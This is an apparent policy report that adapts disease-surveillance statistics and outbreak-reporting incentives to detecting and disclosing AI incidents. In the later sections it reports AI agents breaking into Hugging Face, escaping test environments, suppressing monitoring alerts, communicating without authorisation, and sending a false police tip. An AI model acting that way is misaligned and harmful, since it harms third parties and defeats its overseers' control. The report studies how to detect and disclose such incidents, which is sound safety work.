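| Visits | 20 | 23 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 31 |

The baseline for day 10 is days 1 to 7, which have a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of 2.16. The threshold is 21 + (3 × 2.16) = 27.5, so 31 visits raise an alarm.

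Without the two-day gap, the baseline would be days 3 to 9, which include the start of the rise. The threshold would be 32.0, and the rule would miss the outbreak on day 10.

A threshold based on one week of data is unreliable. If counts follow a bell curve and the analyst knows the true mean and standard deviation, counts exceed the threshold by chance on about 0.13% of days. Estimating both from seven days of data raises that to about 1.5%, compared with about 0.3% for 28 days.

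*Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* tested several improvements, including longer baselines, separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, and an adjustment for the total number of visits. New York City's health department found that the first two made little difference when applied to its data, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. It kept the adjustment for total visits and raised the smallest standard deviation the rule could use from 0.2 to 1. Under the old minimum, a single visit after a week with none could raise an alarm.

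More elaborate methods can do better. Noufaily and colleagues compared methods on artificial data resembling England's, with simulated outbreaks added. The method designed for England's daily data detected the most outbreaks and was typically two to three days faster than the others. But in a comparison using ten years of Ethiopian malaria data, described in *Beyond traditional surveillance* (May, Chretien and Pavlin, 2009), simple weekly cut-offs worked as well as complicated formulas.

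### False alarms from many data streams

An agency that watches 500 data streams, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per day, should expect:

500 × 0.005 = 2.5 false alarms a day

That is about 900 false alarms a year. If the streams are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm on 92% of days. England analyses more than 12,000 series daily, which at the same rate would produce 60 false alarms a day. Real outbreaks are much rarer, so the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real) is low. The weekly vaccine test described earlier limits the risk of a false alarm over a whole study, but this rule keeps producing them for as long as it runs.

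A system in Cincinnati searched emergency calls for signs of contaminated drinking water. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* reports 85 alarms between January 2008 and May 2009, about five a month, all of them false. Many involved so few cases that health officials had little interest in them, and the operators added another condition to reduce the number of alarms.

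Staff may also respond inconsistently. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* followed 1,969 alerts about respiratory illness in Ontario, Canada, and found that local health units took some action after 48% of them. Units that received standard support for responding acted on 41% of their alerts, and the others acted on 55%. The records were too incomplete to show which group made better decisions.

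### Earlier warnings in French Guiana and Papua New Guinea

French Guiana had its largest dengue outbreak on record in 2006. Meynard and colleagues conclude that the army's syndromic system, which covered 3,000 military personnel, detected the outbreak three to four weeks before the other systems. Their week-by-week results show a wider range, with the full alarm coming two weeks before the army's ordinary clinical system reached the same level and five or six weeks before the civilian laboratory system did.

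The army sprayed its camps with insecticide, destroyed mosquito breeding sites and told personnel to cover up. Confirmed dengue reached 5 per 1,000 in the army and 13 per 1,000 among civilians, but the two groups differed in too many ways for the researchers to tell whether the alarm had prevented any cases. The new system also had too little history to provide a baseline, so they had to improvise one from older records in the clinical system.

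*Dengue disease surveillance* (Runge-Ranzinger, McCall and colleagues, 2014) describes the army's system as six times more sensitive than laboratory reporting, though less specific. The sixfold figure probably comes from civilian data. Civilian authorities added syndromic surveillance in April 2006 and counted 16,200 suspected cases, 6.5 times the 2,500 that laboratories confirmed. Some of the suspected cases were probably not dengue, so the real gain in sensitivity was smaller. May and colleagues cite another set of 7,195 fever cases, of which 8% proved to be dengue.

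The army's system cost €275,000 to develop and about €235,000 a year to run, or nearly €80 for each person it covered. In a survey of its users, 68% said it was not always available when they needed it, and 83% of those who analysed the data wanted a standard procedure for responding.

Papua New Guinea tried a much cheaper system, in which staff at nine hospitals and health centres counted patients with any of eight syndromes and sent the totals by mobile phone each week. The pilot cost about $45,000, excluding staff. *Mobile Phone–based Syndromic Surveillance System, Papua New Guinea* (Rosewell, Ropa and colleagues, 2013) found an average reporting delay of 2.4 days, compared with 84 days for the national paper system. At three hospitals, the phone system recorded 18 suspected measles cases and the paper system recorded 19, while officers who visited the hospitals to search for cases recorded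 five.

The paper system found about as many cases as the phones did, but its reports arrived nearly three months late. The authorities did not fully investigate any of the 18 cases. One site sent no reports for six months after losing its phone's SIM card.

### Small gains in Europe and in simulated anthrax attacks

European countries already had faster reporting than Papua New Guinea, so syndromic systems had less time to save. *Meeting the International Health Regulations (2005) surveillance core capacity requirements* (Ziemann, Rosenkötter and colleagues, 2015) found that they were about half a week ahead of traditional surveillance on average in the 2009 influenza pandemic. This average uses the best result for each system. The system in Leuven, Belgium, counts as a week early because one way of comparing the data gave that result, although its alarm came about 1.4 weeks late. But the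 average leaves out differences in reporting speed. Syndromic data usually arrive daily, while reports from doctors and laboratories can take a week.

The same systems were useful in 2010, when volcanic ash from Iceland spread over Europe. They were the only health surveillance measuring the ash's direct effects. None produced a signal connected to the ash, and the public in England learned this a day after the eruption began.

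In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (2006), Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues measured the trade-off involved in raising an alarm earlier. They simulated 3,000 releases of anthrax spores near Norfolk, Virginia, and added the resulting patients to real records of clinic visits. Without syndromic surveillance, doctors detected the outbreak from a blood test after about four days.

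| | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks the system detected | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Outbreaks it detected before doctors did | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average time gained | About 1 day | About 8 hours |

Delaying anthrax treatment by one day can cause thousands of deaths. But some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could cancel the whole gain from early detection.

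The evidence is weaker still for contaminated drinking water. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* (Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 studies and found no conclusive evidence that the method works. Sensitivity was below 50% in the studies of real data that reported it, and only 4% to 14% for medicine sales in San Francisco. It was generally above 70% in simulations, which suggests that simulated outbreaks are easier to detect than real ones.

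Getsova and Rangelova report more encouraging results, with signals 2 to 14 days ahead of laboratories in many studies. But the average sensitivity they report for emergency department data is only 47%, and they warn that this average combines very different studies.

### Google Flu Trends

Internet searches can be among the earliest signs of illness. *Success Factors of European Syndromic Surveillance Systems* (Ziemann, Fouillet and colleagues, 2016) compared nine systems on seasonal influenza. The systems ranged from 2.5 weeks ahead of traditional surveillance to two weeks behind it, and all four that used web searches or helpline calls were ahead.

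Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known system of this kind. Its developers compared the 50 million most common American searches with CDC's weekly influenza figures for 2003 to 2007, and kept the 45 that matched best. The service could estimate influenza levels one to two weeks before CDC published its figures.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) tested the Google Flu Trends model in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. The model explained 91% of the weekly variation in national figures on the data used to build it, but only 64% on later data. For New York, the share fell from 89% to 3%.

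When a new influenza virus reached the United States in spring 2009, Google Flu Trends detected only 3% of the extra illness that doctors recorded. Google rebuilt the model using data from the pandemic. In the 2012–13 season, the new version estimated that influenza-like illness peaked at 10.6% of doctors' visits, when the true figure was 6.1%. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the new version also placed the peak three weeks late.

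Correlation alone would not have revealed either failure. The model's estimates rose and fell roughly with the epidemic, so they explained about 90% of the weekly variation within each of the two periods. But they were badly wrong about the epidemic's size, which an alarm threshold depends on.

Olson and colleagues suggest that people had changed how they searched, and that the later epidemics differed from earlier ones in season, location and the ages they affected. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the service's bad reputation is "probably misplaced", because the best-known criticism followed a season with unusually large errors. This is a fair defence of using the service in ordinary winters, but a warning system is most useful when the season is unusual.

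### When syndromic surveillance helps

Large events are easier to detect. In the anthrax study, larger releases set off alarms more often, and several of the water studies concluded that an outbreak of fewer than 1,000 cases would probably go unnoticed. Fast-growing events are also easier to detect, because a slow rise becomes part of the baseline. The time an alarm saves depends on how long the alternative takes, which was four days for anthrax and 84 days for reports in Papua New Guinea.

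The normal level has to be stable too, and an emergency can disturb it. In a survey during the SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, 66.7% of people said they had stayed away from hospitals for fear of infection, according to *An Epidemiological Network Model for Disease Outbreak Detection*. *The COVID-19 pandemic* reports that in England in March 2020, heart problems made up the same share of emergency visits as before, but the number of heart patients had fallen by almost half. The share with respiratory infections rose sharply, although their number had hardly changed. Analysts therefore need to watch both the count and the share.

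Finally, someone has to investigate the alarms, preferably using a system that is already in place. During a deadly *E. coli* outbreak in 2011, Germany set up emergency department monitoring eight days after its national institute learned of the first cluster, and hospitals had to report by fax or email.

Some AI incidents meet these conditions better than others. The false tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police was a single message and would not have changed any daily count. The roughly 18,000 posts that AI agents left on a small German wiki might well have changed one. Syndromic surveillance is better suited to detecting a fault that affects many sessions at once than one agent breaking into one website.

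### Five early signs for AI models

The signs in this table are illustrations of what a developer, a deployer or an authority could count.

| Early sign | Who holds the data | What else could cause it | What would confirm an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents connect to unusual internet addresses | Whoever runs the computers: the developer, a cloud host or the deployer | A new software tool, or a supplier that has moved its website | A network log that matches a transcript, and a task that did not call for the connection |
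| More actions that safeguards block or people reverse | The developer for blocks; the deployer for restored files and cancelled payments | A stricter safeguard, new customers or a software bug | A random sample of the actions, checked against users' instructions |
| A cluster of similar complaints | Support staff at developers and deployers | Press coverage or an organised campaign | Several complainants' transcripts that contain the same failure |
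| More abuse reports at outside services | Websites, web hosts and software registries | Human attackers and ordinary bots | A session in a developer's logs with the same time and target |
| A change in behaviour after an update | The developer; deployers for their own use | New users, harder tasks or different settings | The same tasks run on the old and new versions |

**Outbound connections.** The baseline for a test environment that should have no internet access is zero connections, so a single one is enough to raise an alarm. Such an alarm might have revealed Anthropic's four hacking-test incidents the same day instead of months later. Agents in ordinary use go online constantly, so analysts would need a separate baseline for each kind of task.

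**Blocked and reversed actions.** Analysts should look for sudden falls in these counts as well as rises. If a safeguard stops working, the number of blocked actions drops to zero, which could be mistaken for good behaviour. Reversals take longer to appear because somebody must first discover the problem, such as a deleted file, but they include actions that the safeguard let through.

**Complaints.** Publicity prompts people to report old problems, so analysts should count complaints by the date of the session, not the date of the complaint. The proportional reporting ratio described earlier can also show whether one kind of complaint is unusually common for a model. OpenAI noticed the flattery in its GPT-4o update because many users posted about it, and a daily count of such complaints might have raised the alarm sooner.

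**Abuse reports.** An outside service can see suspicious activity but often cannot identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026. In another case, a software registry removed a Claude model's malicious package within an hour. The registry had a warning on the first day, but the warning never reached Anthropic, which could have traced it. If services reported the time and network address of suspicious activity to a shared contact point, developers could search their logs for a match.

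After an update, a developer could track how many steps an agent takes per task, how often it asks permission and how often it refuses. None of these behaviours is harmful in itself. An agent that suddenly asks permission half as often may have become more competent or more reckless, and the developer would have to read its transcripts to find out which.

Combining companies' data can reveal a rise that no single company would notice. Suppose 40 deployers use the same model, and on one day each deployer's complaint count is one standard deviation above its mean, which is too small a rise to set off its alarm. If the deployers are of similar size and their usual fluctuations are independent, the combined total is 40 ÷ √40, or about 6.3, standard deviations above its mean. An outage at the developer could produce the same result, so investigators would have to rule that out first.

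False alarms should be easier to check for AI than for disease. An epidemiologist may have to telephone clinics and wait for laboratory tests, but a developer with stored transcripts can read twenty of the sessions behind an alarm within a few hours. Buckeridge and colleagues note that more false alarms may be acceptable when staff can dismiss them with little effort, so a developer could set a lower alarm threshold than a health department. This check would not be possible for customers whose transcripts the developer deletes immediately.

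### Why model updates break the baseline

In fever surveillance, the underlying diseases change slowly, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight. The new version may take more steps per task, have different safeguards, or attract customers who want to try harder work. Any of these can change the number of blocked actions, so the previous month's count is no longer a reliable baseline.

The standard rule soon stops raising alarms about a lasting change. Suppose the counts in the earlier table were reversed actions instead of hospital visits, and stayed at 31 a day after day 10. The rule would raise alarms on days 10 and 11 and then stop, even though the problem continued, because by day 12 the higher counts would have entered the baseline and raised the threshold to 32. A 28-day baseline would take longer to absorb the change, but if the developer updated the model every month, the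 baseline would nearly always mix two versions.

Developers can avoid much of this by running the old and new versions side by side. For a week or two after release, software sends a random share of sessions to each. Both versions then face the same mix of customers and tasks, and the same news. An invented example shows the advantage:

| Version and period | Sessions | Reversed actions | Per 1,000 sessions |
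|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, week before the release | 100,000 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Old version, week after the release | 100,000 | 280 | 2.8 |
| New version, week after the release | 100,000 | 290 | 2.9 |

Most of the increase in reversals must come from something other than the update, such as harder tasks, because the old version's reversals also rose, from 200 to 280. Comparing the new version's 290 only with the previous week's 200 would wrongly attribute the whole 45% increase to the update. The difference of 10 between the two versions is well within chance, which would typically produce a gap of about √(280 + 290) ≈ 24. If the old version had stayed at 200, the difference would have been 90, about four times what chance would typically produce, and the developer would have had good reason to pause the release.

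Software must assign sessions to versions, because users who choose the new version themselves may be doing different work. If one session affects the next, as when an agent returns to the same files, the developer should assign each customer to one version instead. The comparison works better for early signs than for rare disasters. With 100,000 sessions on each version, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would appear about once per version, which is too few to compare.

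The overlap also lets the developer adjust the old baseline for the new version. In this example, the new version has 290 ÷ 280, or about 1.04, times as many reversals as the old one on the same work. The developer can multiply the old version's recent counts by 1.04 to get a new baseline immediately, although the ratio is uncertain by about 8% either way. A side-by-side comparison cannot reveal a flaw that both versions share, so the developer still needs to search transcripts and take complaints seriously even when the two rates match.

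## Why those who know of an incident do or do not report it

A developer that confirms an incident still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Governments have long faced the same decision about epidemics, and some have suffered heavily for disclosing them.

### What openness and secrecy have cost countries

In January 1991, Peruvian health officials identified cholera on the coast north of Lima. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned perishable food from Peru, and within two weeks the European Community was boycotting all Peruvian fish. Yet WHO and CDC knew of no cholera outbreak traced to imported food, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000).

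In September 1994, a hospital in Surat, India, admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonic plague. The government could wait a week for laboratory confirmation or declare an outbreak immediately, and it declared one. Other countries stopped flights and food imports, although WHO asked them not to. WHO's investigators later found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat, but an Indian institute reported that no case met WHO's laboratory standard.

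South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and many governments cut off flights from southern Africa within days.

| Event | Reported loss | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1991 | Over $770 million in trade and $150 million in tourism | Estimates |
| India, 1994 | Over $2 billion in total, and at least 2.2 million tourists | Estimates |
| South Africa, 2021 | About 1 billion rand ($63 million) in cancelled bookings | Survey of more than 600 businesses |
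| SARS, 2003, worldwide | $30 billion to $100 billion | Models from the time of the outbreak |
| SARS, 2003, Hong Kong | $3.7 billion of output in six months | Calculation from national statistics |

The table's two estimates for Peru add up to $920 million, but *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts the combined loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million. Some tourists would have avoided a country with cholera even if no government had restricted trade.

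The South African figure is closer to a measurement, but it covers only the first few days. It also leaves out airlines, restaurants and shops, according to Majola (2021) in *Omicron variant travel bans further squeeze domestic tourism in the country*. Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules* also reports that businesses expected to lose 78% of their summer trade, a projection based on the early cancellations. When the European Union lifted its flight ban after the peak season, the South African Government was still quoting a loss of "over R1 billion".

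SARS is the best-known case of concealment. The outbreak began in southern China on 16 November 2002, but the health ministry did not report it to WHO until 11 February 2003, 87 days later, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. China then kept WHO's teams out of Guangdong province until April. The disease reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and killed about one in ten of them.

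Keogh-Brown and Smith (2008), in *The economic impact of SARS*, found much less economic damage in national statistics than had been predicted. Only three of the 15 countries and territories with usable figures showed a noticeable fall in output, and Hong Kong's had recovered by the end of 2003. These losses come from the whole epidemic, and nobody knows how much of them a prompt report would have prevented. Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong bore part of the cost, although none of them had concealed the outbreak.

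### A model of the decision to report

Malani and Laxminarayan's model has three players: a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners, and WHO. The country first chooses how much to spend on surveillance. If it detects an outbreak, it decides whether to report. A report brings medical help from WHO and restrictions from trading partners, while silence brings neither. The outbreak then either dies out or becomes an epidemic. The country reports if:

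S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y

A government that weighs only its own country's interests reports an outbreak if the resulting restrictions would cost the country no more than outside help would save it on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that help lowers the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%, and that an epidemic would cost the country $5 billion. Help then saves $1 billion on average, so the country reports only if restrictions would cost $1 billion or less. Because this calculation leaves out harm to other countries, a government may stay silent when the world as a whole would gain from a report.

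The same calculation affects how hard the country looks for outbreaks. If the restrictions would cost $800 million, the net gain from reporting is $200 million. With a 5% chance of an outbreak each year, raising the chance of detection by one percentage point is then worth only $100,000 a year (0.05 × 0.01 × $200 million). If the restrictions would cost $200 million, the net gain is $800 million and the same improvement is worth $400,000 a year. Free laboratory equipment may help a country find outbreaks, but it does not change what the government gains or loses by reporting them.

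A later version, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), allows for imperfect evidence. It finds that restrictions imposed on suspicion alone can encourage reporting, because a country that has already lost trade has less to lose by confirming an outbreak. Better tests may not lead to more reports, since a more convincing report brings harsher restrictions. Rumours are less likely to have this effect.

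Laxminarayan and Malani (2009), in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, suggest making restrictions proportional to the outbreak's size at the time the country reports it, which would reward early reports.

Evidence from Africa suggests that governments respond to such incentives. After a meningitis outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and paid particular attention to those from affected countries. In 1996, an international programme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported epidemics. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports from 54 African countries. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by an extra 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rules, then rose by about 6 points a year after the vaccine programme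 began. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar change.

The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries historically prone to the disease. A country inside the belt could not plausibly claim to have no cases. The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the later rise, because the fall shrinks to 3.4 points and is only marginally significant with measles as a control. WHO standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine programme began, which may explain part of the rise.

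### Illustration: how discovery and safe harbour affect the choice

A simpler inequality adds the chance that somebody else will reveal the incident. An organisation reports when:

L − B < q(L + P)

Someone who knows of an incident can expect to lose less by reporting it than by staying silent if L − B < q(L + P), where L is the loss from disclosure, B is the benefit of reporting, q is the chance that the incident is discovered anyway, and P is the penalty for concealment. If L is 100, B is 10 and P is 50, then 90 must be less than 150q, so reporting is the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeds 60%.

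Suppose the law offers safe harbour, a promise of reduced liability or penalty for those who report promptly and fully. Reporters lose only 40, while organisations caught concealing an incident still lose 150. The net loss from reporting falls to 30, and the threshold to 20%.

An authority can get an organisation to report an incident by improving outside detection or by reducing what the organisation loses by reporting. With these figures, an organisation reports if that loss is below 10 + 150q, where q is the chance of outside discovery. The loss must be under 40 when q is 20% and under 70 when q is 40%, so raising q by 10 percentage points has the same effect as reducing the loss by 15 units.

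Safe harbour and outside detection can only partly replace each other, because safe harbour can waive a fine but cannot stop customers from leaving, and outside detection is little help with incidents that leave no trace outside the company. Raising the penalty for concealment from 50 to 350 would also lower the threshold to 20%, but it would give companies more reason to hide the evidence.

### What happened to the developers that disclosed

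OpenAI was unlikely to be able to keep the Hugging Face break-in secret. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July is therefore weak evidence that it would disclose an incident nobody else had noticed.

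California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It would be far larger if the court counted every person who received a misleading statement, as Californian courts have done in some earlier cases. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a court order changing OpenAI's practices.

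Other developers could take the suit as a reason to disclose less or to disclose more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general cites OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less. But the attorney general also alleges that OpenAI told the public it had lost control of agents in testing only 27 times, then admitted to investigators that it had happened more than 80 times. He says the company answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

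OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, and was still investigated there. The office questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. If that is right, OpenAI would have risked a worse investigation by not reporting it.

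Anthropic's disclosure in July is better evidence of willingness to report. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing, so the chance of discovery was probably low. But the company started searching two days after OpenAI's announcement, when other developers were already under suspicion. According to the outbreak model, confirming a problem is less damaging at such a time.

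Disclosure still brought criticism. US Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic in September that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He demanded the logs and asked how often models used inside the company had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. Much of his criticism relied on facts that Anthropic had supplied. He also complained about what Anthropic had left out, so a shorter disclosure might not have satisfied him.

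Late notice brought further criticism. Philadelphia's police criticised Anthropic's delay over the false murder tip, and OpenAI apologised to Australia for its handling of the Medicare case. Prompt notice would have avoided some of these complaints, but a detailed notice is also risky. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what engineers knew and when, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. A company may therefore report on time but give few details.

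A stock market listing gives a company more reason to report an incident, but also more reason to hide it. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public in the United States. Bad news can lower a listed company's share price, but American law lets investors sue if the registration document leaves out an important fact. In a 2018 study in the *Review of Accounting Studies*, Amir, Levi and Livne compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of disclosure for the first group and by 3.6% in the month of discovery for the second. Companies probably withheld the worst attacks, so concealment probably explains only part of the difference. The researchers estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

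The benefits of disclosure are harder to measure. A company that discloses an incident can present the facts before a newspaper does, may keep its customers' trust, and can get help from outside investigators. No authority offers AI developers anything as useful as the vaccine that African governments received. An authority could offer a confidential comparison with other developers' incidents, or help finding and warning the organisations affected.

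### Deployers, evaluators and employees

A deployer, such as a hospital that discovers its AI software has been giving wrong doses, has different incentives. Laxminarayan and Malani apply their model to hospitals deciding whether to report medical errors. A report may drive patients away, but it may also help staff prevent further errors. A hospital that uses AI may depend on the developer to fix the software, so it has a stronger reason to report if the model is at fault than if its own staff set the software up badly. Reports from deployers may therefore make developers look responsible for more failures than they are.

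Outside evaluators often see incidents before anyone else, but reporting one may lose them work, because the developer usually pays them and can hire someone else next time. An evaluator that set up a faulty test would also be reporting its own mistake. Confidentiality clauses may also forbid evaluators from reporting. A law could require them to report serious incidents directly to an authority and void any contract term that prevents this, so that developers could no longer avoid reports by choosing a discreet evaluator.

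Employees know the most about an incident but often lack the power to act on what they know. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists named fear of economic damage, fear of the media and a lack of authority among the obstacles to reporting outbreaks. One had investigated cholera in a tourist town that did not want to declare an outbreak. Casar writes that a team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were communicating without authorisation, but that nobody escalated it as significant. The reason may have been misjudgement rather than fear, in which case legal protection would not have helped.

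Employees who report wrongdoing can face retaliation. In a 2010 *Journal of Finance* paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who revealed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in industries without such rewards.

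Employees of AI developers may also own shares in their company, so they can lose money when it gets bad publicity. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped those terms after the news site Vox reported them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who reveal illegal acts, but that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

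California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees who assess or manage critical safety risks for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or for reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But SB 53 would probably not have protected an engineer who told the State Department about the 20 visa applications, because the episode posed no catastrophic risk and probably broke none of the law's rules.

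### Evidence for safe harbour and the risk of shielding negligence

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misreading the same instructions. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a confidential reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

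In 2001 Denmark made incident reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and pilots, but also confidential and largely free of punishment. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control service, wrote in 2003 that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, a better like-for-like measure, rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The increase shows that controllers had been keeping incidents to themselves, but it does not show that flying became safer.

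Researchers have proposed similar protection for AI developers. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbour to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, also suggests a kind of bond, which developers pay in advance and get back gradually if they take part in good faith. A developer that concealed an incident would risk losing the money not yet returned, which would raise P in the inequality.

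The comparison with aviation is limited because pilots risk their own lives and licences, whereas an AI developer is a company that may face thousands of claims from other people. Safe harbour could let it avoid paying for harm caused by its carelessness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm as an essential backstop, with no blanket safe harbour.

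Aviation provides an example of such abuse. The FAA also runs a programme that lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing and correcting their own violations. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without compulsory inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, although the airline kept flying the aircraft for more than a week, on about 1,450 flights. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. Without the inspectors, the voluntary report might have protected the airline from any penalty.

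In the earlier illustration, a company that conceals an incident with a 30% chance of discovery loses 45 on average (0.3 × 150). With safe harbour, it reports and its net loss is 30. The authority learns of the incident, but an incident now costs the company a third less, so the company has less reason to prevent the next one. Better outside detection avoids this drawback, because at a 70% chance of discovery the company reports without any relief and its net loss is 90.

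A smaller concession would preserve more of the incentive to be careful. If reporters lost 54 instead of 40, their net loss would be 44, still less than the 45 from concealment. An authority cannot know these amounts precisely, but it could waive its own fines for prompt reporters while leaving victims free to sue. It could also exclude deliberate violations, repeated failures that the company had promised to fix, and incidents that someone else reported first. Southwest would not have qualified for protection if companies had to stop the dangerous activity first.

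### The wish to know less

South Africa suffered from Omicron travel bans partly because its laboratories were good at finding new variants. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken before the flight bans, so the variant was already in Europe, but southern Africa bore most of the early restrictions. A developer that searches its transcripts thoroughly is in a similar position, because it finds more incidents to disclose.

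Continuing the illustration, suppose a company that never looked for an incident can honestly say it did not know. If outsiders discover the incident, it loses 100 but pays no penalty for concealment. At a 30% chance of discovery, each choice has this average cost:

| What the company does | Without safe harbour | With safe harbour (reporters lose 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, finds the incident and reports it | 90 | 30 |
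| Searches, finds the incident and conceals it | 45 | 45 |
| Does not search | 30 | 30 |

Without safe harbour, the company does best by not looking. With it, searching and reporting would cost the same as not looking if the search were free. Because the search costs money, the company still prefers not to look. Relief large enough to make a company report what it already knows may therefore be too small to make it search. The smaller concession, with a net loss of 44, would make not looking even more attractive.

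Searching also lets a company fix a failure before it causes something worse, an important benefit that the table leaves out. Laxminarayan and Malani found that countries are more likely to invest in surveillance for diseases they can control. By the same reasoning, developers would search hardest for failures they can correct cheaply, such as a faulty test environment, and less hard for those that might force them to withdraw a profitable model.

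An authority could instead penalize companies for failing to search. If the penalty were 50 for an incident that a reasonable search would have found, not searching would cost a company 45 on average, as much as concealment. California's case against OpenAI already points in this direction, because the attorney general alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of trouble in the weeks before the attack. A court or regulator would need a standard for a reasonable search to apply such a penalty fairly. The planted transcripts described earlier could provide one, since a developer that found nearly all of them would have good evidence that it had searched properly, even if it had missed a real incident.

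## How the International Health Regulations carry a warning between countries

A government that expects an outbreak to hurt its trade has a reason to hide it, and the International Health Regulations are the main rules meant to overcome that reluctance. WHO's member states adopted the current version in May 2005, two years after SARS, and it took effect in June 2007. The previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and gave WHO no formal right to act on anything except government reports. The current version covers any illness that could seriously harm people in other countries, whatever its cause. By December 2011, WHO had posted 24 American events on its secure website, including an oil spill and contaminated supplies of the blood thinner heparin, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

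### From German hospitals to WHO

In May 2011, hospitals in northern Germany admitted patients with bloody diarrhoea and kidney failure, caused by a rare strain of *E. coli*. Ziemann and colleagues report that the outbreak had gone unnoticed for about two weeks, mainly because information moved slowly from local to regional to national offices. The national institute heard of the first cluster on 19 May.

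WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) gives national officials 48 hours to assess an urgent report, using a decision chart in Annex 2. They must always notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. The swine influenza that English laboratories found in a pensioner in 2023 was therefore notifiable, even though the patient had already recovered at home.

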